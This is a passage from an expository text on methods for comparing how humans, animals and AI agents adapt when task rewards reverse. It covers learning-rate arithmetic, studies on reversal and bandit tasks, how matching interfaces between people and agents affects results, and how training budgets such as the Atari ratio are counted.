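Suppose a player has learned the odds, so the old button has a value of 0.8 and the other 0.2 at the moment they swap. Suppose also that the player sees what both buttons would have paid on every trial and updates both values. On average, the values after n trials are

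Q_old = 0.2 + 0.6 × (1 − α)ⁿ

Q_new = 0.8 − 0.6 × (1 − α)ⁿ

They cross when (1 − α)ⁿ falls to one half. With a learning rate α of 0.1, this takes 6.6 trials, so the new button is ahead after 7. With α at 0.3, it takes 1.9, so the new button is ahead after 2.

Most tasks show only the outcome of the button the player pressed. The new button's value then stays at 0.2 for as long as the player ignores it, while the old button's value falls towards its new average, which is also 0.2, and on average never drops below it. A player who always presses the higher-valued button therefore switches only after a run of bad luck, which means four losses in a row with α at 0.3, as in the earlier example, or fourteen with α at 0.1.

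A softmax player switches sooner because it sometimes presses the other button even while valuing it less. With β at 5, it does so on about 5% of trials just after the swap and more often as the values converge. If every choice and payout is replaced by its average, the values cross after 16 trials with α at 0.1 and after 5 with α at 0.3. When the player sees both outcomes, they cross after 7 and 2 trials at the same learning rates, so the extra delay comes entirely from not seeing the unchosen button's payout.

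A player can supply the missing information if it knows that the buttons are opposites, because a loss on the left is then evidence for the right. It only has to keep track of one number, its belief that the buttons have swapped. Take again a player who expects a swap on 5% of trials. Two losses in a row, each with a chance of 0.8 if the buttons have swapped and 0.2 if not, have this effect:

1. Before the first loss, the belief is 0.05.
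2. The loss raises it to (0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.17.
3. The buttons may swap before the next trial, which makes it 0.17 × 0.95 + 0.83 × 0.05 = 0.21.
4. The second loss raises it to about 0.51.

The other button is now a slightly better bet, so the player switches after two losses. If it had expected a swap on only 1% of trials, the same arithmetic would have given 0.17 after two losses, 0.46 after three and 0.77 after four, and it would have switched after the fourth. The two players interpret each loss the same way and differ only in how often they expect a swap, but a researcher who fitted the simple value rule to their choices would probably report two different learning rates.

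A researcher can run the task with frequent and with rare reversals to test whether a player has a fixed learning rate or has learned to expect reversals. A player with a fixed learning rate updates by the same fraction of each prediction error on both schedules, while a player who infers reversals should come to switch after fewer losses when reversals are frequent. A player who adapts faster to later reversals than to the first has also probably learned that reversals happen.

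Knowledge of a task can even slow a player down if it doesn't include the possibility that the rewards will change. In the experiment by Ez-zizi and colleagues, people saw a patch of black and white dots, judged whether it was mostly light or mostly dark, and chose a shape whose reward depended on the answer. The researchers made the patches hard enough that each person would judge about 65% correctly. Earlier simulations had compared two learners on this kind of problem. A simple learner credited each reward to the type of patch it had identified. A Bayesian learner, which updates its beliefs by the rules of probability, also used the reward to revise that identification. The simple learner adapted when the rewards reversed, but the Bayesian one did not unless the patches were easy to read, presumably because it treated each surprising reward as evidence that it had misjudged the patch.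 People generally detected the reversal, and the simple model described their choices better than the Bayesian one.

### When waiting pays

Switching faster is not always better, because some losses are only bad luck. The table shows calculated results for players who switch after one, two or three losses in a row.

| Losses in a row before switching | Average trials until the player leaves the good button by mistake | Average trials to leave the old button after a reversal |
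|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 30 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 155 | 4.8 |

The best rule depends on how often reversals happen. When they happen every 40 trials, switching after two losses works about as well as switching after three, and both work better than switching after one. When they happen every ten trials, switching after three losses is clearly the worst of the three rules.

People sometimes switch too soon. In the 75/25 task, they chose the better button more often than the two-loss rule did on the second trial after a reversal, but less often on the two trials before the reversal. Counting only errors after reversals would make people look better than the rule, although they chose the better button less often overall.

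A tendency to repeat choices can also be useful. Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri (2024), in *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning*, simulated populations of 1,000 value learners over 200 generations. Each learner played 160 trials, after which the worst 5% left no descendants and the best 5% left two each. Selection favoured high learning rates and a tendency to alternate when learners faced a new pair of buttons every five trials, but a tendency to repeat when each pair lasted 80 trials. In nearly all the environments without reversals, the surviving learners also learned more from wins than from losses. A player who responds weakly to losses may therefore be well suited to a stable task, but would be at a disadvantage after a reversal.

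With more than two options, abandoning the old favourite and choosing a good replacement are separate problems. In *Reinforcement Learning with Brain-Inspired Modulation can Improve Adaptation to Environmental Changes*, Chalmers and Luczak (2022) gave agents seven options whose reward odds changed every 100 steps. An ordinary value learner did best with a very high learning rate, usually between 0.7 and 1.5, which made it quickly drop a favourite that had stopped producing rewards. But it then switched to whichever option happened to produce the next reward. Chalmers and Luczak multiplied each update by the probability with which the agent had chosen that option. The old favourite still lost its value fast, but a single lucky reward now raised the value of a rarely chosen option only slightly. The change increased total reward when there were few options and reduced it when there were many,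 because the agent then took too long to settle on one.

### People, macaques and rats

Comparisons between species face the same problem of interpretation as comparisons between people and programs, and some use closely matched tasks. *Prefrontal scaling* gave 32 people and three macaques a reversal task in which the correct option was always rewarded and the other never was. After an unrewarded choice, people switched 96% of the time and macaques 71%. People typically made one error at a reversal and recovered at once, while the macaques took several more trials. The difference is large, but the statistical tests treat the macaques' 207 sessions as separate observations, so the extremely small p-values provide little evidence about macaques beyond these three.

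Win-stay-lose-shift described people best only when rewards were certain. In the 75/25 task, the gradual value-learning rule that had fitted the macaques described people best too. People therefore seem to switch at once when a loss can only mean that the odds have changed, and to respond gradually when it might be bad luck, so it would be wrong to conclude that they simply have a higher learning rate. The macaques may have updated more slowly, or they may never have learned that a single loss was proof of a change. Their choices in one task with one kind of feedback aren't enough to tell which.

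In *Identification of conserved frontal neurophysiological markers of cognitive flexibility*, Der-Avakian, Barnes and colleagues (2025) tested 54 people and 11 rats on the same 80/20 schedule for 300 trials, with a reversal after every eight correct choices in a row. People completed 4.4 reversals per 100 trials and rats 2.6. In both species, individuals who left the better option more often after a loss completed fewer reversals (a correlation of −0.58 in people and −0.73 in rats). Part of this correlation results from how reversals are triggered, since leaving the better option breaks the required run of eight.

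In the fitted models, the learning rate had no detectable relation to the number of reversals in either species. The number of reversals was related to the parameter β, which describes how strictly an individual follows its learned values. Individuals who followed them more strictly completed more reversals (0.65 in people and 0.69 in rats). With only 11 rats, the study could have missed a moderate effect of the learning rate, but the result suggests that more reversals don't necessarily mean faster learning. The study can't show why people did better than rats, because the researchers explained the task to the people but trained the rats on it.

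### Agents trained on changing tasks

Researchers call the memory-based agents described earlier meta-trained, because they practise on many versions of a task before the test. van den Berg, Roelfsema and Bohte (2024), in *Biologically plausible gated recurrent neural networks for working memory and learning-to-learn*, built one simple enough to show how the memory adapts. Each memory unit M combines its old content with a candidate C, computed from the latest input:

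M ← k × M + (1 − k) × C

The gate k ranges from 0, where the network overwrites its memory, to 1, where it preserves it. The update M ← M + (1 − k)(C − M) has the same form as the value rule for the button task, with 1 − k as the learning rate. But the network recalculates k from its input at every step, so it can keep a memory on one trial and replace it on the next. Training sets the weights used to calculate k. The network learned an effective policy for a two-option reversal task this way.

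The review *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* describes the result of such training as a "prior" over tasks and notes a formal link with Bayesian inference. A network trained on games with frequent reversals has an expectation of reversals built into its weights, much like that of the player who expected a swap on 5% of trials.

Tuzsus, Brands and colleagues compared agents of this type with people in *Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners* (2024). They trained 24 network designs on restless bandits with four options, for up to 50,000 games each, and chose the design with the lowest regret. Then they froze the weights and ran 30 copies on the same 300-trial problems that 31 men had played in an earlier study.

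The networks and the people ended with about the same regret, and a Bayes factor of 4.3 gave moderate evidence of no difference. These networks used the best of 24 designs and had been trained heavily. The typical design did less well.

The networks reached that score while switching options less often than people did, on 14.5% of trials compared with 31.5% (both medians). In the fitted models, repeating earlier choices was worth a bonus of up to 16.6 points to the networks and 9.7 to people. People also favoured options they were uncertain about because they had not tried them recently, which researchers call directed exploration, while the networks slightly avoided such options. These estimates call for some caution because the fitted model predicted more switching than the networks or people showed.

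The contrast comes from how people and networks acted on their uncertainty, not from a difference in learning rate. The best-fitting models for both assume the player fully knows how the payouts drift, and they set the size of each update by how uncertain the player should be about the option. People gave up some immediate reward to check neglected options, which probably helped them find improved ones sooner. The networks kept that reward but found improvements later, and the two policies earned about the same on this task.

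### Language models on bandits and switching tools

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, compared language models with data from the same 31 people on the same drifting task, running each model 15 times in each setting. This time people had the lowest regret. Letting the models reason before each choice reduced their regret considerably, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 came closest to people. The models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current models.

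The models increasingly chose the option that had paid best so far until about round 50, then began to spread their choices again, while people stayed fairly steady throughout. UCB, a standard bandit algorithm that assumes the odds never change, had a similar early peak. Zhang and colleagues conclude that both the models and UCB committed too early, as if the rewards were fixed, and adjusted only after strong evidence of change. This suggests a wrong expectation about the task more than slow updating. That explanation also fits the tie that Tuzsus and colleagues found, since their networks had practised on drifting payouts. However, the comparison is only suggestive, because the networks and the language models differ in far more than their practice.

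The language models did about as well as people on a two-option task with fixed odds, in which 45 people had each played 20 games of ten rounds. A study that never changed the rewards would therefore not have found the gap between the models and people.

Low lose-shift rates in language models are harder to interpret. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, ran GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and a DeepSeek model through 200 games of 100 trials in each condition. At the least random output setting, the models switched after only 1–10% of losses. When both options gave a reward 25% of the time, so that there was no reason to prefer either, the models chose one option on at least 80% of trials in at least 90% of games at that setting. People in an earlier study split their choices about evenly on average.

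But the odds in this experiment never changed. At 75/25, a player who has found the better option should ignore losses, and in their better settings the models earned about 73 or 74 points, compared with an average of 75 for perfect play. Their persistence after losses would lose them points if the odds reversed. The models also had to answer with a single token, the unit of text they produce, which left no room to reason. The fitted learning rates were low, between 0.09 and 0.33, but the fit capped β at 5 and almost every estimate of β reached that cap, so the learning rates may partly reflect the limit.

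Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, tested newer models on a practical version of the problem. An agent had to complete scheduling tasks with three groups of interchangeable tools, only one of which worked at any time. The working group changed without notice at turn 15. At turn 40, Ye split each session into three copies. In one, the original group started working again. In another, a group that had never worked started working. In the third, nothing changed. The test had no human players, so it can't show whether humans or agents adapt better, but its design distinguishes between several explanations that a single reversal could not.

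After the original group came back, 52% of GPT-5.5's relevant tool calls went to it, the same share that went to the working group when nothing changed. The share was this low because GPT-5.5 was calling several groups side by side, not because it adapted slowly, and it completed the task on nearly every turn in both cases. It had more difficulty when a group that had never worked before took over. Only 25% of its relevant calls went to that group, and it completed the task on 87% of turns. Returning to a known option and discovering a new one are different abilities, and the gap was wider for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5, which sent 82% of its relevant calls to the working group when the original came back and 17% when a new one took over.

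Ye then added an instruction to reuse the last tool that had worked and to switch groups after a failure. The main score multiplies the shares of correct calls after each change, so a score of 1 means every call went to the working group.

| Model | Score without the instruction | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
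| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 0.32 |

GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro could evidently detect a failure and act on it, so their low scores came mostly from the strategy they had adopted. For the other two models, being told the right strategy was not enough. Each score with the instruction comes from only eight runs, but the improvements for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro are too large for the small sample to matter much.

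In their card-sorting experiment, Li and colleagues told both people and models that the rule could change, though not when or how. The experiment therefore compares only how players respond to an expected kind of change, not whether they discover that rules change at all. Some errors that look like slow adaptation may also be lapses of memory. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, people's average score rose from 0.78 to 0.84 when they had the history of the task, though the sample was only 11 people.

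### New rewards in a familiar world

Changing the reward function can test what a player knows with almost no contribution from the learning rate. Suppose a player knows three routes through a forest. Route A leads to 10 units of wood, route B to 10 units of stone, and route C to 6 units of each. Until now, only wood or only stone could be sold on any given day, and the player has learned to take A on wood days and B on stone days. Today both sell for one coin per unit, so A and B are worth 10 coins each and C is worth 12.

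A player who stored only each route's value under the old prices has to learn again by trial and error. A player who remembers what the familiar policies lead to can work out those policies' new values and will take A or B straight away. A player who plans with a full map will take C. The first choice, before any feedback under the new prices, helps to show which kind of knowledge the player has.

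Tomov, Schulz and Gershman used this logic in *Multi-task reinforcement learning in humans* (2021). They gave people a two-step choice task with changing reward functions and compared their choices with those of several algorithms. The standard algorithms either learn values directly or plan with a model of the task. Of the two multi-task algorithms, one re-values old policies under the new rewards, and the other estimates values for new reward functions from those it was trained on. Across three exploratory experiments and a larger preregistered one, the people who had learned the task behaved most like the algorithm that re-values old policies. That algorithm adapts immediately, but it can miss an option like route C that was never the best before.

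Experiments with changing goals can also compare people with meta-trained agents. *Goal-directed navigation in humans and deep reinforcement learning agents* reports that people generally headed towards the goal, but relied on steps they knew between places when they were beside a landmark or the goal. Deep networks trained on many such problems developed a qualitatively similar mix of strategies. The researchers gave the networks an imprecise memory for locations to imitate the limits of human memory, so the resemblance may depend partly on that choice. Running the same networks with a perfect memory would show how much the resemblance depends on it.

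## Matching what each player sees and can do

A person and an agent can face the same rules and rewards through different interfaces, and the interface alone can make one of them look slower or less able. The navigation networks' imprecise memory is one example of this problem. The interface is everything between the player and the task: the form of the observations, the controls, the timing, the memory aids and the feedback.

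### Performance, competence and three remedies

Firestone, in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), approaches this problem by distinguishing performance in a test from underlying competence, as linguists and child psychologists do. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but poor motor control could explain that. So psychologists showed babies objects that either rested on a surface or floated in mid-air. The babies stared longer at the floating ones, which suggests they expected unsupported objects to fall.

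A fairer test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees might fail to learn English only because they can't produce its sounds, so researchers tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never learned its grammar.

Current agents can also perform below their ability. *LiveCraft* (Xie, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI agents in the game Minecraft. GPT-6 Astra scored lowest when it played from screenshots, but it quit all 16 of its screenshot runs on the survival tasks with most of its time unused. In the settings where it kept playing, it got about as far as the others.

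One of three remedies Firestone describes is to give machines the same limits as humans. In image recognition, for example, tiny changes to a picture of a cat can make a network label it a dog, though people don't notice the changes. When researchers put a model of the human retina in front of the networks, the changes that still fooled the networks made the cat look more like a dog, and people who saw the picture briefly also called it a dog.

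Another way to match the players is to give humans the same limits as machines. Some networks must choose from a fixed list of labels, and they label certain noise patterns "crossword puzzle". When people also had to choose from such labels, they agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.

It can also be fairer to give each player its own version of the task. People can recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph, but their accuracy drops sharply once the patch shrinks past a critical size. Networks' accuracy seemed to decline gradually, but researchers had tested them on patches selected for people. When the patches were selected for networks, the networks' accuracy dropped sharply too. Psychologists similarly reward rats with water and adults with money. The two versions may end up testing different things, so the researcher has to show that they still share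 a task structure.

Firestone doesn't expect every study to use all three remedies. Researchers should either test whether a limitation explains the gap or argue that it doesn't matter.

### The form of the observation

A program can send the same game state as pixels, a grid of numbers, text or a list of objects. *Agentick* (2026) describes a benchmark that offers every task in five forms and lists only one, a drawn image, as suitable for people. A language model reading text and a person looking at the screen therefore get different observations in the same task.

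The forms can also contain different information. *GlyphBench* (2026) compares three of them for the survival game Craftax. The text version names overlapping objects, and the character grid gives the player's exact position. In the picture, the player has to work out what each object is and which way the character faces, but can see the light fade gradually. The two text forms use a cut-off for darkness instead.

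People usually do better with pictures, but models vary. *VisGym* (2026) reports a test of models on four puzzles, each shown both as an image and as text characters. GPT-5 did better with text on most of them, often with three to four times the success rate. On a puzzle with matchstick equations, however, all the models did much better with the image, probably because the digits were badly drawn in the text version.

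In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, Banwait (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the opening level of one ARC-AGI-3 game in several forms. With the screen as a 64×64 grid of raw numbers, the model used 200 to 300 actions and never reached the goal. With an image it needed 12 to 24 actions, and with an added description of the scene it needed 12. A person needs about 10. The format can therefore make a large difference, but each result comes from a single trial on one level, so the size of the usual effect is unknown.

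*VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides broader evidence from 25 of these games. Replacing number grids with images in the official setup raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13 to 47 out of 100. In a richer harness that let the model look back at earlier screens, number grids did about as well as images, so the effect of the format depends on the rest of the interface. However, drawing the same games in 3D lowered the score in the richer harness from 99 to 84.

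A person and a program remain unequal even when both receive pixels as input. Canaan, Salge and colleagues point out in *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019) that the program can still judge far more accurately whether an opponent is within range of a spell.

The simplest check is to give a few people exactly what the agent receives. This would have exposed a problem in one of the ten browser experiments run with AI agents in *CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). In that experiment, 200 dots move for two seconds and the player reports their overall direction. People respond faster when more of the dots move together. None of the 21 agent sessions with enough data showed this pattern, but the agents saw only one still screenshot per step, and a person could not have seen the motion in it either.

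Another check is to remove part of what the agent observes. Fernandez and colleagues repeated four experiments without screenshots, so the agents received only the page's text and a list of its buttons and fields. Scores fell by 31% to 53%, and the fall was statistically significant in three of the four experiments. The agents probably used the screenshots largely to find their way around the page rather than to see the test pictures, because the score fell by 49% for spotting phishing emails, which were entirely text, and by 43% in a picture-memory test.

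No people have yet completed CogArena's own versions of the experiments. Its human baselines come mostly from data that the original studies released, so a gap between people and agents may partly reflect differences between the two versions. For example, the pictures in CogArena's memory test are probably easier to tell apart than the original photographs, which would give the agents an advantage.

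An experiment that tests how the form of observation affects performance should keep everything else the same. In *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), agents that received images of text-based programs completed fewer tasks than agents that received text. The image condition also used a different evaluator, so the paper rightly does not attribute the difference to the images alone.

### Controls

High-level commands give an advantage to the player who has them. In one LiveCraft setting, the agents had commands that found a path, collected materials in bulk or fought the dragon automatically, and they could get information about objects hidden from view. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 99 out of 100 on the survival stages with these commands and 30 with screenshots, keyboard and mouse. The commands helped much less on mazes, puzzles and other maps made by players, where the model's average rose from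 11 to 40. Researchers can find such a mismatch by counting the key presses each command replaces, or by letting a person play with the agent's commands.

Renaming the controls may have little effect on performance. *GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 34 browser games, once with raw keyboard and mouse commands and once with named actions such as "move left". Each model's average progress differed by at most 1.8 percentage points between the two. Each named action stood for one fixed low-level command, so the named actions did little more than the raw commands.

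The effect of the controls can also depend on what the player observes. Xie and colleagues varied both in a test where the game paused while the agent thought. The tool commands in this test covered only local actions, such as mining a block, unlike the automatic routines. The table shows Claude Opus 5.5's average score on eight survival stages.

| Observation | Keyboard and mouse | Tool commands |
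|---|---|---|
| Screenshots | 38.4 | 32.6 |
| Text | 38.6 | 81.0 |

This agent's score more than doubled when text replaced screenshots and tool commands replaced the keyboard. A researcher who tested each change separately would have concluded that neither helped. Each stage had only one run per setting, and text alone raised the scores of the other three agents. But two of those agents gained far more from tool commands with text (28 and 48 points) than with screenshots, and no agent gained more than 9 points from tool commands with screenshots.

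Controls can also affect people's choices. In the walking experiment in *Sensorimotor features of a reversal learning task bias decision behavior*, each of the 90 people played 160 trials walking to the computers and 160 with the computers within reach. About half walked first. People chose the better option equally often in both setups. But those who walked first repeated their previous choice more often once the computers were within reach, after both wins and losses, and their recent wins influenced their choices more. Those who walked second showed no significant difference between the setups. The order of the setups changed how often people repeated their previous choice by about 11 percentage points.

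People who often repeated their choices in one setup tended to do so in the other (correlations of 0.48 to 0.68), and the influence of recent wins was similarly stable (0.58 to 0.65). The 11-point shift may therefore not matter much in a study that only ranks people, but a comparison with an agent depends on the absolute level. For that purpose 11 points is large, given that people and networks in Tuzsus and colleagues' drifting task differed by 17 points in how often they switched.

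The walking may be only part of the explanation. If people repeat their choices more as a session goes on, this would add to the setup's effect in one group and reduce it in the other, producing the same pattern. Another group that played the same setup twice would help separate the two explanations.

### Reaction time and frame rate

Networks trained on fast games usually react faster than people. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), agents playing capture the flag tried to tag a newly visible opponent after 258 milliseconds on average, while people took 559. The agents also hit 80% of the time, compared with 48% for people, so delaying their reactions would have removed only part of their advantage.

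In *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the developers delayed their agents' actions by an average of 230 milliseconds to match the reaction time of professional players. They also gave both sides the same type of character and the same skills. An aggressive version of the agent beat professionals 11–1, a balanced version lost 5–7 and a defensive one drew 5–5. All three versions had the same delay, so the differences in their results probably reflect their fighting styles.

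A researcher should measure how long people take to respond to the same event in the same task, rather than reuse the 230 milliseconds for another game. Adding it to the capture-the-flag agents' 258 milliseconds, for example, would give 488, which is still faster than people were. Actions per minute need a separate limit, as *At Human Speed* (2018) notes, because people act only when they need to, while an agent may act at every opportunity.

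Large language models, by contrast, are usually slower than people. In CogArena, agents took up to about ten times as long as people to respond, mostly because the model had to process a screenshot before each response. Fernandez and colleagues therefore switched off the response deadlines and compared response times only within a session, for instance between easy and hard trials. Comparing an agent's response time directly with a person's would mostly measure the speed of the computers running the model.

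Pausing the game while the model computes its next action removes most of this handicap. In LiveCraft, pausing cut the death rate of agents using screenshots from 10.5 to 5.7 per hour of game time. The agents still didn't complete any survival stages, so time pressure was not their only problem.

Running a game in real time can even help a slow agent if the number of actions is limited. Ouyang and colleagues gave agents 100 actions per task. When the game paused while the agent thought, each action usually ran it for 0.2 to 0.5 seconds, so 100 actions gave less than a minute of play. In real time, two Qwen models took 2.4 to 6.4 seconds per step, which gave them between four and eleven minutes. Their success rates were 12% to 14% with pauses and 16% to 17% in real time. For this reason, Ouyang and colleagues warn against comparing the two sets of results.

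A limit in minutes puts slow agents at a disadvantage. *GUI Agents for Continual Game Generation* (2026) describes a test in which people and agents had the same browser, window size, number of attempts and time limit of five minutes per level. The conditions were carefully matched, but an agent that needs six seconds per action can make only 50 moves in that time. The log should record game time, clock time and the number of actions.

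The frame rate should also match. An agent in LiveCraft could hold down a key for up to 20 seconds of game time before it received another screenshot, while a person would have seen everything in between. People can play at the agent's frame rate, or the agent can receive more frames.

### Memory and feedback

An agent that can read a complete written history has an advantage over people who have to remember what happened, so *DiG-bench* shows people the full history below the game and encourages them to make notes on paper. But an agent without a history may be unable to solve a task that people solve from memory, as happened with the clockwise rule in the Game of Hidden Rules.

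More history doesn't always help an agent. When Ouyang and colleagues gave one Qwen model the last two rounds of play instead of none, its average progress rose from 30.0% to 30.6% with named actions and fell from 30.3% to 28.7% with keyboard and mouse. Both changes are small, but they suggest that a list of past clicks and key presses may be harder to use than a list of named actions.

Researchers can test the effect of memory by giving people the agent's log or taking the log away from the agent. This effect is harder to isolate when other things change too. In LiveCraft, agents using screenshots earned most of their points early and then stalled, while agents with tools kept improving. The tools included a map and notes, which suggests that memory helped, but they also changed what the agents observed and how they controlled the game.

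A study should also report whether players could write and run code. The student players in *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) used the agents' interface but were not allowed AI tools or code. In Banwait's test, the ability to write and run code reduced actions from 12 to 6, fewer than the human baseline.

A player who gets more information after each action has an advantage. A person sees the whole screen change, including any animation, while an agent may receive only the final frame or a list of altered cells. Banwait reports that a model with only the altered cells could step on a switch, miss its effect on an icon across the screen and conclude that the switch did nothing. Feedback can also leave out failed actions, as the agents' history did in the original Game of Hidden Rules experiment. A researcher can find such gaps by listing everything each player receives after one successful action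 and one failed action.

### When equalising removes the ability

Matching what the players see and can do may remove the ability that the study is about. Pausing the game makes it pointless to test whether an agent can act in real time, and a list of objects gives the agent the understanding of the scene that a study may be trying to test. Canaan and colleagues add that a strict demand for equal observations would rule out any meaningful progress in video-game AI until researchers had essentially solved computer vision. They note that most people who admire an expert player aren't thinking of the ability to recognise pixels.

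Whether to limit an agent's reaction speed depends on the claim. Fast reactions count towards a claim that the agent wins more games than people, but they confound a claim that it plans better. Researchers can also run the task with and without the limit and use the difference in results to estimate how much reaction speed contributes.

The limit in the retina experiment was useful because it changed what reached the network without training it to copy people's answers, so the resemblance that followed was informative. Some gaps remain even under fair testing. Firestone cites a study in which nine image-recognition networks had to judge whether two shapes were the same. The networks stayed at or near chance, though they easily learned to judge whether one shape was inside another. People and networks had the same two possible answers, and poor eyesight could not explain why people did better.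 On one problem people needed six examples, while the best network could not do significantly better than chance after a million. This is strong evidence about those networks, which date from 2018 or earlier, but not about current models.

### Crossing the interface with the player

The most convincing design tests people and agents on two interfaces each. A practical procedure is:

1. List the observations, controls, timing, memory aids and feedback for each kind of player, using the actual logs.
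2. Ask a few people to play with exactly what the agent receives.
3. Choose two interfaces that keep the rules, rewards and odds the same, such as a moving picture with a keyboard and a paused text version.
4. Assign different people to each interface and start the agent afresh, so that learning on one doesn't carry over to the other.
5. Compare the gap between people and agents on the two interfaces.

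Suppose players need the following numbers of trials to recover from a reversal. The figures are invented.

| Player | Picture | Text |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4 | 9 |
| Agent | 12 | 5 |

A study that used only the picture would find that people adapt eight trials faster, while one that used only text would find that the agent adapts four trials faster. Neither result would support a general claim about which adapts faster. If the agent had instead needed 12 trials with the picture and 11 with text, and people had needed 4 and 5, people would have led by eight trials and six, and the choice between these interfaces could not explain most of their lead.

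Measuring the change in a gap with this design takes about four times as many players in total as measuring a single gap with the same precision, because the design has twice as many groups and each must be twice as large. Some interfaces, such as a grid of 4,096 numbers, are also unsuitable for people.

A study should at least run each agent under two interfaces and report both results. If people beat the agent's better result, the case for a human lead is stronger. If the human result falls between the agent's two results, which player is better depends on the interface. The two interfaces should differ in both observations and controls if possible, because changing only one can hide a large effect, as it did for Claude Opus 5.5 in LiveCraft.

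## Matching practice and prior knowledge

A person and an agent can use the same interface but have had very different amounts of practice. The training budget is the amount of task experience and computation a player has had before and during the test. "The same amount of training" can mean equal experience, time, computation or skill, and matching one of these usually leaves large differences in the others.

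### Five meanings of equal training

Giving the human and the agent the same number of steps in the task supports a claim about sample efficiency, or how much experience a player needs to reach a given level. The Atari 100K benchmark sets such a limit for agents. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) gives the limit as 400,000 frames per game, or 100,000 decisions, since the agent acts once every four frames. That is a little under two hours of play. The meaning of "step" needs checking, because *Simple, Good, Fast* (2025) uses it for both frames and decisions, and confusing the two changes the limit fourfold.

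Comparing people and agents over equal clock time supports a claim about who achieves more in an hour. *AI GameStore* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 106 people and seven pretrained models on 100 games, with two minutes of game time per game. The game paused while the models worked, which let them take 12 to 18 times as long as people. The best model scored 8.5% of the human median. With equal clock time, the models would have had seven to ten seconds of play per game. The models date from 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

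Matching learners on computation supports a claim about which algorithm makes better use of its hardware. Agents with the same amount of experience can use very different amounts of computation. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) reports that training on the Atari 100K budget took 4 to 4.5 hours per game on one graphics card for the agent DreamerV3, and 145 to 150 hours for DIAMOND. There is no agreed unit of computation for people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* estimates that a person's brain uses about 0.6 cents' worth of electricity in a 90-minute test session, for which the organisation paid $115. The payment is about 19,000 times the electricity cost, so the choice between them could decide whether the person or the agent looks cheaper.

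Training humans and agents to the same skill level lets a study compare how they respond to a later change, such as a new rule, but not how quickly they reached that level. In *HackAtari* (2024), people practised a game until they felt comfortable with it. The researchers then tested them on the game before changing it. Requiring both humans and agents to reach a set score would be a stricter criterion.

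Finally, a study may compare players who haven't trained on the task. This supports a claim about how well each handles something new with what it already knows, but either may still have practiced similar tasks. *Game2Player* (2026) reports that small models trained on a collection of games gained more than 20 points on GameWorld, which shares no games with that collection. A study should therefore report both players' experience with similar tasks.

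A study that counts only an agent's final run leaves out the play used to choose its settings. Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Reason to Play*, tuned one of their networks by trying 256 configurations for each game. Researchers' own knowledge of a game can also reach the agent through the choice of settings. In the Atari game Freeway, a player scores only by crossing a road, which random moves almost never achieve. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) describes changing a setting for this game alone to make the agent's early moves less random.

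### The Atari ratio

The networks that Blüml and colleagues tested had a common training budget for Atari, 200 million frames per game. At 60 frames a second, that is

200,000,000 ÷ 60 = 3,333,333 seconds ≈ 55,600 minutes ≈ 926 hours

A typical human participant plays for 10 to 15 minutes, so the network gets about 3,700 to 5,600 times as much play.

Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017), in *Human Learning in Atari*, recorded how people play during that quarter of an hour. They assigned each of 127 people to one of four games that were new to them and compared their scores with those of Double DQN (DDQN), a 2015 refinement of DQN. They chose two games on which the fully trained network beat people and two on which people beat the network. On all four, people passed the score that the network had reached after 115 hours within a few minutes of play. On Frostbite and Venture, they also passed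 the score it had reached after 920 hours.

On three of the games, people also reached the level of DeepMind's professional game tester, who had practised each game for two hours. This result is weaker than it looks because the human curves show each person's best score so far, which can only rise and benefits from luck, while the tester's score is an average.

The ratio of 3,700 includes only time spent playing the game. A 25-year-old who is awake for 16 hours a day has spent about 146,000 hours seeing and acting, roughly 160 times the network's 926. The network had to learn to see from scratch, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. After 46 hours, it had presumably learned much of what it needed to recognise on the screen, and it trained for another 874 hours. On Frostbite, people matched all the gains from that later training within 15 minutes.

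A language model's pretraining is even harder to count than a person's lifetime of experience, and it may include guides to the game being tested. Neither can be converted into frames. The Atari ratio is therefore a reasonable measure of how much new experience each player had, but not of how well each learns from scratch, because only the network started that way.

### Hiding what people already know

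Researchers can make a person's prior knowledge less useful, though they can't erase it. For *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) built a platform game in which the player must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy. They told players nothing about the goal. They then redrew the game several times, keeping its rules, rewards and shortest route the same, and gave each version to a new group of 120 people. The table gives the averages.

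| Version | Minutes to finish | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects drawn as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space filled with textures like those of platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Dangers drawn as coins and ice cream, the ladder as fire | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Textured space, with every platform and ladder looking different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
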